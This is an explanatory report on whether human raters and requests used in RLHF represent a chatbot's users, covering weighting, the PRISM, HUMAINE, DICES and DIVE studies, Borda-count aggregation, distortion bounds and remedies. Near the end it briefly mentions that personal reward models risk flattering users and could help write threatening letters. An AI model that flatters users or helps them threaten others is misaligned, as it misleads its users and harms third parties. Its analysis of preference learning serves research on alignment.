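The developer may not need to ask many users. Suppose it asks 100 randomly chosen users in group B, and 50 prefer X. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the raters' 30% is clearly too low. Combining the users' figure for group B with the raters' figure for group A gives an overall estimate of 60%, plus or minus about 5 points. That margin is slightly wider than the weighted estimate's, but the new estimate is right. The developer should check group A too, because it has no evidence yet that group A's raters are typical.

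### What held-out raters and high agreement show

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of raters held out of training nearly as well as the choices of raters they were trained on. This tests only whether preferences carry over to other raters hired through the same process. Unscreened raters also preferred InstructGPT, but they came from the same suppliers. Ouyang and colleagues call that comparison preliminary and say more work is needed on broader groups of users and on requests where people disagree.

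A harder test would hold out all the raters from one country or supplier. For instance, a developer could train a reward model on American raters' preferences and see how well it predicts those of raters in India. It would be better still to test the model on choices that users made for themselves, much as Microsoft checked its labellers' judgments against those of Bing's searchers.

A high rate of agreement between raters, which developers also report and readers may take as a sign of quality, can mean that the raters are all alike. Suppose users form two equal camps that want opposite answers to a quarter of requests and the same answers to the rest, and that each person gives their camp's answer 95% of the time. Two raters from the same camp will agree about 90% of the time, but two raters from a large pool drawn equally from both camps will agree only about 80% of the time. The pool that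 represents users therefore has the lower agreement rate, and a developer could raise it by removing one camp.

### PRISM and the effect of who is asked

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to widen the rater pool for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* by recruiting 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. Participants talked with language models and rated the replies to their own prompts.

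The researchers recruited 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States to match simplified census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Prolific's workers elsewhere were concentrated in Europe and North America, so the researchers ran 33 separate national studies and set quotas to give each region similar numbers. The resulting pool is far more varied than most, but it does not represent the world's population. Britain and the United States supplied about 40% of it, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. The two census-matched samples were also somewhat skewed, and the researchers could only partly correct this.

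The researchers then ranked the models using different parts of the data. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among American participants, one version of Llama fell seven places in Asia, and one version of Mistral rose seven places in Africa. Chance probably accounts for some of these shifts, since the top ten models were hard to separate when the researchers repeatedly drew 100 people at random.

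The researchers also simulated letting different groups choose a model. In each round, they took the model that a sample of people rated highest on average and calculated how well it suited everyone else. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a model that served people badly. In the American data, a sample of 100 men made a worse choice for the population than a sample of 100 people of all genders.

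A sample of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative sample of 100, but its choices left non-white Americans worse off. White participants were the majority, so sampling only them may have identified the majority's favourite more reliably. A developer that looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the less representative pool.

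No sample could have satisfied everyone. In the American data, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of winning when a participant compared it with three others, versus 25% for a model picked at random.

PRISM-X tested whether training on this broad pool produces a model its members like. Kirk and colleagues trained one version of a small Llama model on everyone's pooled ratings, and another that also learned from each person's own ratings. The 530 returning participants compared both with the original model, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the pooled version 4.3 points higher than the original and the personalised version 5.8 points higher.

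About three quarters of the improvement came from pooled feedback. The people judging the model had supplied some of its training data, so this result doesn't show that outsiders would like it equally well. Both trained versions also wrote longer answers, and the pooled version's advantage shrank considerably once the researchers controlled for length.

Average preferences can match closely even when individual judgements often differ. In the study, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the experiment's four models, one of which received personal details in its instructions. The simulated participants' average preferences were almost perfectly correlated with the real ones (0.98 or higher), though a high correlation is easier to get with only four models. For a given person and conversation topic, however, a simulated participant given the real transcripts picked the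 same favourite only 40.1% of the time. Guessing would have scored 25%, and people's own ratings matched their own rankings 68.8% of the time. A developer doing step 4 should therefore compare judgements item by item as well as overall.

### HUMAINE and the census

Prolific has also run a much larger study of its own, *HUMAINE*, to find out which models people prefer, and "why and for whom". *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes data from 23,404 British and American participants. Each talked to two unnamed models at once about a topic of their choice, for at least three turns, and then said which was better overall and on four narrower qualities. The researchers set targets for 22 groups, each defined by country and either age, ethnicity or politics.

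HUMAINE adds a term for the person judging to the Bradley–Terry formula. The advantage of model A over model B for a particular rater is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

where θ is a model's general score and u is the sum of three adjustments to it, for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group. Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on roughly the scale of one. The chances that A wins, that the two tie and that B wins are in the proportions exp(η) : ν : exp(−η), where ν measures how readily people declare a tie. To rank the models for the whole population, Petrova and colleagues average the adjustments using each group's share in the census. This is weighting again, applied to the model's estimates for each group instead of to individual raters.

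A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. Among Britons, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older people.

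Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so their ranks would shift somewhat between groups even if all groups had the same tastes. But the researchers recruited similar numbers for each group, so chance should have affected ethnicity and politics at least as much as age. Chance is unlikely to explain why the figure for age is about twice as large. Researchers using a pool like InstructGPT's, with hardly any older people, could miss this difference entirely.

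HUMAINE's target population is closer to possible users than to current ones, because the census includes people who never use chatbots. Its participants still had to be on Prolific, and a 65-year-old who takes paid online studies may differ from others of that age in ways that weighting can't correct. Petrova and colleagues mention other limits, including that the study covered only two countries and didn't group people by gender or education. The formula also adds separate adjustments for age and ethnic group, which is accurate only if age makes the same difference among Black Americans as among white ones. All three researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that carefully recruited participants matter, but they have published the data for others to check.

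The dataset has kept growing, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a version with 174,000 votes on 33 models. Some groups still have few votes. For an analysis of 15 of the models, one ethnic group supplied 14,266 votes and another 1,392. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so the smaller group averaged about 13 votes per pair. If those votes split evenly, the margin of error for one pair would be about 27 percentage points. A formula that combines information across pairs and groups can reduce this margin, but partly by assuming that the small group resembles the others.

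### The requests have to be representative too

Raters who resemble users in every way could still give misleading results if they judge the wrong requests. Mehrotra and colleagues faced this problem when they asked whether Bing served some groups of users worse than others. They analysed 32 million views of results pages from two weeks in 2016, using four signs of satisfaction, including how often people reworded a search and how many results they clicked on and stayed with for more than 30 seconds.

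Older users did better on all four measures, but the age groups had searched for different things, so this did not by itself show that Bing was failing younger people. Among older users, 30% made searches for a particular website, compared with 13% of younger users. Younger users made more of the rare searches that are harder for search engines. When the researchers kept only cases where the age groups had typed the same query, seen the same results and finished on the same page, most of the difference disappeared. They found no difference between men and women before or after this step.

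The matching left 19,000 of the original 16 million queries, mostly popular and easy ones, so we can learn little from it about unusual searches. Two other methods kept a wider range of queries and suggested that older users were slightly more satisfied. But that difference may not reflect satisfaction, because if older people read more slowly, they will stay on more pages for over 30 seconds whether or not they like them.

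Preference data has the same problem. In PRISM, older participants asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people in any other region did. A model's popularity also depended on the subject. Zephyr, a small open model, ranked high when Kirk and colleagues asked people to raise something controversial and much lower when they could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Differences in subject don't explain all the disagreement, though, because people also disagreed about the answers to nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?"

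HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics, but they were talking to a chatbot because a study had asked them to. They sought information in about 72% of their conversations and technical help in only 2.4%. Safety seldom came up in a way they could judge, which may be why they declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time. A company whose customers mostly want help with software would learn little from the overall ranking, even if the participants matched the census.

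A developer can weight requests with the same formula it uses for people. If technical help makes up 30% of its users' requests but 2.4% of its data, each technical help conversation gets a weight of 12.5. This weighting reduces the effective sample size to less than a quarter of the original, so collecting more technical requests would usually be better.

Raters and requests can each be representative of a chatbot's users, yet the raters who judge one type of request may differ from the users who send it. Suppose half of the users and half of the raters are over 50, and people over 50 send 90% of the questions about retirement. If software assigns requests at random, raters under 50 will judge about half of the retirement questions, although users under 50 sent only a tenth of them. The developer should match raters to requests, or at least check whether older and younger raters judge retirement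 questions differently.

### Reporting the uncertainty

A margin of error covers only random sampling error. A developer that claims its rater pool is representative should also report the target population and the date, how it recruited people, how many it invited and how many took part. It should name the traits it weighted on, give the effective sample size, and list any groups too small to draw firm conclusions about. Most usefully, it should report how far raters' judgements differed from those of users on the same items.

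The developer can also calculate how much the people who did not answer could change the result. Suppose it had to invite 250 users in group B to get its 100 judgements, and half of those who replied preferred X. If all of the other 150 preferred X, the true figure for those invited would be 80%, and if none did it would be 20%. With group A at 70%, support among all users could then be anywhere from 45% to 75%.

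That range is too wide to be very useful, and its ends are implausible. The developer could instead assume that people who did not reply differ from those who did by at most 10 points. Support in group B is then between 44% and 56%, and support among all users is between 57% and 63%. Adding the sampling margin of about 5 points widens the range for all users to between 52% and 68%. The assumption might be wrong, but readers can see it and substitute their own.

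At every value in that range, most users would prefer X, so the developer can choose X with reasonable confidence. If the range had included 50%, the developer would need more data, and another hundred replies from group B would help far more than another thousand from group A.

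## Whose preferences survive in the trained model

A developer can recruit raters who closely match its users and still train a model that suits only some of those users. Training combines many people's choices into one set of scores, and some people's preferences affect those scores much less than others'. The harm depends partly on how much people's preferences differ.

### How much groups of raters differ

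Preference data usually has three to five labels per item, too few to compare groups of raters. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. They aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white raters in each of three age groups. After removing 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast, they had 104 judgements of every conversation.

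Which group of raters agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed with one another most on a standard measure of reliability, while white raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer. The in-house experts who write the safety guidelines labelled 30% of the conversations "unsafe" when most raters said "safe", and the reverse happened on another 4%. A model trained on the experts' labels would therefore be more cautious than most of these raters wanted. That caution may be right, because an expert can recognise a danger that other people miss.

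In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study, known as DIVE, of AI-generated images. Their 637 raters came in about equal numbers from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, such as Black women aged 18 to 27. Each rater saw about 50 of 1,000 pairs, each made up of a prompt and the image a model had generated from it, and scored how harmful they found the pair and how harmful they thought others would find it. The raters' agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

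Raters' group membership explained very little of this disagreement. A Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a white rater for the same kind of image, where 50% would mean no difference. The chance was 55% for women compared with men, and 50.3% for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. If scores follow a bell curve, 57% means that ethnicity accounts for only roughly 1.5% of the variation in Black and white raters' scores.

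The gaps were even narrower when raters predicted other people's reactions (53%, 52% and 50.2%). A developer that asks raters to judge on the public's behalf may therefore see smaller differences between groups than exist in the raters' own reactions.

Small differences can still change decisions when they are all in the same direction. Rastogi and colleagues simulated the common practice of averaging five ratings per image. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, and counted the images that the group would usually flag and the others would usually pass. Black, Latino and South Asian raters each had 24 to 28 such images among the 450 that concerned bias, or 5% to 6%.

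Rastogi and colleagues sometimes found differences between raters when they combined traits, such as race and age, that they missed when they looked at one trait at a time. They divided the level of agreement among a group's members by the group's level of agreement with everyone else. The result was about 1.4 for Black raters aged 18 to 27, but only 1.04 for all raters of that age.

These figures probably overstate how much ordinary images divide people, because the researchers chose images on which safety raters trained in company policy had already disagreed. This choice also affects their finding that those policy raters missed many cases of bias that the broader pool caught. Each image had six earlier verdicts, five from policy raters and one "unsafe" from the person who had submitted it, and the researchers prioritized images with a 3–3 split. On those, only two of the five policy raters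 had said "unsafe", so their majority verdict was always "safe". However, two automated safety filters that played no part in the selection also missed many cases of bias, so the selection does not fully explain the finding.

### Group averages and individual raters

Even if Black raters find an image more harmful on average, a particular Black rater may not. Assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much a person's group helps to predict her labels. They used data from 5,002 Americans, who made 111,780 judgements of whether online comments were toxic.

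The researchers started with a language model that had a separate output layer for each rater, trained on that rater's labels. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, level of education or sexual orientation. As a control, they trained a third version with raters shuffled among the groups at random. If group membership carried useful information, the version with real groups should have predicted labels better than the shuffled version.

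Grouping raters by trait did not improve predictions of their labels. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both false alarms and misses, predictions of women's labels scored 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. None of the differences for any trait was statistically significant.

Groups may still differ in their views. The model had already been trained on each person's own labels, about 22 per person on average before the researchers set some aside for testing. Adding a person's age or education then helped little, though it might have been useful without other information about that person. Orlikowski and colleagues also note that they tested only one trait at a time and did not select comments for being about particular groups. Group membership would probably matter more for insults aimed at the group itself.

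The result suggests that demographic quotas are a rough way for a developer to recruit raters with a range of opinions. A developer who cares about a particular disagreement, such as whether people want religious comfort from a chatbot, can ask applicants about it directly.

### Preferences that raters have no chance to express

Preferences can disappear before training begins, because raters can only choose among the replies they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper behind the Community Alignment dataset, gives the example of someone telling a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, a rater who wants a religious one can only choose the secular reply she dislikes least.

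The paper measured how often this is likely to happen. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The participants chose between answers to everyday requests, such as for help with writing or travel. For each request, the researchers prepared two answers that reflected opposite values and a third that balanced them. One contrast was between traditional and secular values, and another between security and self-expression.

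In every country, the average person's choices were close to the balanced position, but many people leaned clearly in each direction. The 21 language models in the study varied much less. In English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. These were leading models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may differ.

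When a model wrote four answers to the same request, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. If the answers are independent and every request is equally likely to produce a traditional one, each answer has about a 4% chance of being traditional. A rater with traditional values could then express that preference in only about 8% of pairs, those with one traditional and one non-traditional answer (2 × 0.04 × 0.96).

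The researchers found a simple remedy, which they call negatively correlated sampling. They asked a single model to write all four answers at once and make them represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, although the instruction did not mention tradition.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested whether the deliberately varied answers helped training by trying to teach models each of the four values. With answers written in the usual way, models trained on the preferences beat their original versions only about half the time, no better than chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With the varied answers, the trained models won roughly 70% to 90% of the time.

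This experiment shows that a model can't learn even a perfectly consistent preference if the answers being compared hardly ever differ in the relevant way. A developer could therefore recruit a representative pool of raters and still lose much of the benefit by showing them answers that are too similar. The experiment does not show that people would like the trained models, because GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers and judged the results.

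### How training adds up the votes

Suppose raters do see answers that differ in the ways they care about. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what standard training then does with people who disagree. They proved that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule:

Borda count of A = the average, over all the other answers B, of P(A preferred to B)

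The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can fit any set of scores, and raters who compare every pair of answers equally often. It applies to anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data, including who the rater is.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, but the poorer users badly need the information. Suppose answer X leaves out the grant and answer Y includes a paragraph on it. X is better by 0.1 units of utility (a measure of how much an answer is worth to someone) for 60% of users, and Y is better by 1.0 for the other 40%.

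On average, Y is better by 0.34 units (0.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.1), because the 40% who prefer it gain 1.0 each and the 60% who prefer X lose only 0.1 each. But if everyone always picks their favourite, X wins 60% of the labels and the reward model scores it higher. The trained model then learns to leave out what the poorer students need, even though they are fully represented in the pool.

More data would not help, because the labels would be the same if the poorer students gained only 0.1 units from Y, even though X would then be the better answer on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover average utility from choices like these. They also show that the Borda ranking does match average utility if people's views vary in the same way about every answer. The grant doesn't meet this condition because people differ about it much more than about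 most other advice.

The result also depends on which other answers the model writes. Suppose it writes a third answer, Z, that covers only the grant. From best to worst, the better-off students rank the answers X, Y, Z, and the poorer ones rank them Y, Z, X.

| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: no mention of the grant | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
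| Y: a paragraph on the grant | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z: only the grant | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y now has the highest average, so the reward model ranks it first, although no student has changed their mind about X and Y. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda counting can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head, as X does here. The minority gains here only because the model happened to write a bad answer that made Y look good.

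Raters can exploit this. If the better-off students falsely claim to prefer Z to Y, the average for Y drops to 40% and the average for Z rises to 50%. X, the option they wanted, then comes first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. Paid raters probably have little reason to do so, but organised users who care about a political topic might.

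### What hesitation reveals

People don't always pick their favourite, and this turns out to help. Suppose each student chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own utilities. A better-off student, for whom the answers differ by only 0.1, picks X about 52% of the time. A poorer student picks X only 27% of the time. With σ(t) short for 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), the overall share for X is

0.6 × σ(0.1) + 0.4 × σ(−1.0) = 0.6 × 0.525 + 0.4 × 0.269 ≈ 42%

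Y wins, as it should if the aim is the highest average utility. The better-off students choose almost at random, so their choices nearly cancel out and the poorer students' more consistent choices decide the result. Developers usually try to screen out inconsistency, but here they can use it to infer how much people care.

Strong preferences still count for less than they should, because nobody can choose Y more than 100% of the time. If the poorer students gained 10 units from Y instead of 1, the share for X would fall only from 42% to about 32%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be good or bad, since a developer may not want its model to follow whoever feels most strongly.

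### The argument over distortion

How much usefulness can this cost users? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by what they call distortion:

distortion = highest average utility any permitted model could achieve / average utility of the trained model

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users get half of what they could have had. The researchers look for the worst case over all possible groups of users. They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that each user chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a number β. The larger β is, the more reliably people pick the answer they prefer. (This β has nothing to do with the size of the penalty in RLHF.)

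If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many possible answers. Without the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, the distortion of standard RLHF never exceeds the square of that number.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion that no method can rule out | Upper limit for standard RLHF, without the penalty |
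|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

In the grant example, X wins a majority only if β is above about 16. If each student values their less preferred answer at 0, X is worth 0.06 on average and Y is worth 0.40, so choosing X gives a distortion of 6.7.

Nobody knows what β is for real users. Suppose people pick the answer they prefer 80% of the time, which would fit the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If the two answers typically differ by a third of the full scale, β would be about 4. This is little more than a guess, but it suggests the loss could matter without being disastrous.

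The results are much worse once the penalty applies. Gölz and colleagues describe three answers, A, B and C. Most users love C, get a little value from A and get none from B, while a tiny minority wants only B. Raters nearly always see A or B paired with C, so the scores for A and B mainly reflect how well each does against C. Both usually lose, but B scores slightly higher because the minority picks it. If the starting model hardly ever writes C, the penalty stops training from making C common. That leaves A and B, and the model learns to give B, which almost nobody wants.

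With β at 10, three such people in 10,000 are enough if C appears about 22,000 times as often in the comparisons as A or B. The trained model then gives an answer worth 0.0003 on average when it could have given one worth 0.1, a distortion of more than 300. In cases like this, the distortion grows exponentially with β.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in 2026 with *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. Its subtitle calls RLHF "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", where "utilitarian" means aiming for the highest average utility. They also assume that users choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, but study a version of RLHF that caps extreme reward scores. They show that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model writes.

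In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is an upper limit on the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. If no answer is more than 20 times as common in one set as in the other, B is about 3. With no mismatch, the distortion grows in proportion to β, and no method can guarantee better than this by more than a constant factor.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Haghtalab is an author of both, and the 2025 paper already said that its worst case relied on a large mismatch and left open what happens without one. Developers can also control the mismatch to some extent. It should be small if raters compare answers from the model about to be trained, and larger if they compare answers from many other models. Deliberately varying the answers also increases it, but perhaps not by much. In the Community Alignment experiment, doing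 so raised the share of traditional answers from about 4% to at least 15%, a factor of about 4.

The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF "does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences". This claim goes slightly beyond the mathematics, because what usually happens depends on the values of β and B in practice. The claim also becomes weaker as people become more decisive. If they always pick their favourite, as Siththaranjan and colleagues assume, β is effectively infinite and there is no guarantee.

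Both papers on distortion assume that users make the comparisons themselves. If raters make them instead, their misreadings of users add error beyond any distortion. A model can also serve users well on average but serve a group of them badly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) therefore studies how the loss varies across participants or groups, not only the total loss.

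Gölz and colleagues favour Nash learning from human feedback. Instead of giving each answer a single score, it trains the model to win at least half of head-to-head votes, on average, against any other permitted model. Its distortion matches the best possible guarantee in every setting they consider, with or without a mismatch. But it can still do worse than standard training in some cases. In the example of the three answers about the Pell Grant, if students always pick their favourite, Nash learning would always give X because X wins every head-to-head vote. Standard training would give Y, which is more useful on average.

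### What the remedies need and cost

Other remedies try to keep more information about who disagreed, or by how much.

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the spread of opinion about each answer | No information about raters | A separate rule for using the spread |
| Let a chosen jury decide | Many labels from identified raters, and usually their backgrounds | Somebody has to choose the jury |
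| Protect the worst-served group | The group behind every label | Lower average satisfaction; noisy groups can gain too much weight |
| Correct for raters' biases | Labels linked to raters, and some trusted labels to check against | Real tastes may be removed as errors |
| Train a personal reward model | Many choices from each user | Privacy, and little help for new users |

**Learning the spread.** Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a reward model that gives each answer an average score μ and a spread s instead of a single number. The predicted chance that A beats B is

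P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve. If A leads by 1 point and both spreads are 0.5, A should win about 92% of the time. If both spreads are 2, A should win only about 64% of the time. Persistent disagreement therefore shows up as a large spread instead of just pulling the scores together.

Researchers tested a new reward model on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which raters had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They did not give the model the criterion used for each pair, but its scores still revealed the mixture. Differences between the answers explained only 53% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on both sets of labels, compared with 89% for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone.

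The researchers then presented prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. A version that learned a distribution of scores for each answer did so 32.1% of the time when it compared average scores. When it compared scores near the bottom of each distribution instead, the rate fell to 13.4%, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

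The benefit came from using the measured disagreement to be cautious about disputed answers. Caution makes sense for safety, where one serious objection may be a good reason to avoid an answer, but on matters of taste it would favour bland answers that nobody minds much. The experiment also mixed two questions rather than two kinds of people, and it tested only reward models, not a chatbot trained with them.

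In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model predicts how each rater would label an item. The developer picks a jury from those raters, and the jury's predicted votes determine the label. A company could give most of the seats to low-income students for questions about financial aid and choose a different group for medical advice. Weighting raters in the ordinary way can do something similar, but with a jury the developer can change who is represented from one question to the next without retraining the model.

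The method gives the jurors no authority of their own. They also never vote on the new item, so the results depend on how accurately the method predicts their votes. Orlikowski and colleagues report that Gordon's team found an improvement from using group information, but only over a model that predicted a single combined label for everyone. It is unclear whether group information would have added anything to a record of each rater's own choices.

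Ramesh and colleagues (2024) proposed training that gives more weight to whichever group's preferences the model currently fits worst. This prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, but the developer has to decide in advance which groups count. A group can also be hard to fit because its members chose carelessly, in which case it would gain undeserved influence.

Protecting the group with the lowest utility would be harder. Suppose a developer wants to raise the lower of the two student groups' average utilities as far as possible, and counts each group's less preferred answer about the Pell Grant as worth 0. It does best by giving Y one time in eleven, which leaves both groups with an average utility of about 0.09. Always giving Y would produce an overall average of 0.40. If the developer instead assumes that the better-off students start out much better off whatever the chatbot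 tells them, the same rule would always give Y. The developer cannot learn which assumption is right from comparisons, because they show only which answer people prefer.

**Correcting for bias.** If one rater tends to pick the longer answer, the developer can add a term for this to the formula:

P(rater i picks A) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + bᵢ × (length of A − length of B))

Here bᵢ is how much rater i likes length. Training estimates bᵢ along with the scores, and the developer then leaves it out when scoring new answers. This works well if raters were choosing long answers to avoid reading them closely. If users like long answers too, it removes a real preference. The developer can't tell from the labels which is the case, and would need to check against some choices that users made for themselves.

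If a developer corrected raters' labels to match those of its experts, the majority's label would change for about a third of the conversations in the DICES data. Whether this removes errors or overrules the public depends on what the developer wanted the raters for.

A personal reward model learns each user's preferences, which avoids much of the need to combine them, but it needs a lot of data. The typical Community Alignment rater made 67 comparisons, and the typical PRISM participant made 19. Many users would never make that many explicit choices. And in PRISM-X, most of the improvement came from pooled feedback.

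A developer might try to collect less data by telling an AI judge what kind of person to represent. Rastogi and colleagues did this with a small Gemma model. Without any description of the rater, its harm scores had almost no correlation with people's (0.02). Specifying a gender, age group and ethnicity raised the correlation to about 0.23, which is still low. Adding examples of real ratings made hardly any difference. The improvement may have come from telling the judge to represent a particular person, regardless of the details. Researchers could test this by giving the judge the wrong descriptions, much as Orlikowski and colleagues shuffled their groups.

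Training a personal model for each user also carries the risks of following users' own ratings, such as flattery. The model is trained only on its user's preferences, so if a tenant uses it to write threatening letters, the landlord who receives them has no say in its training.
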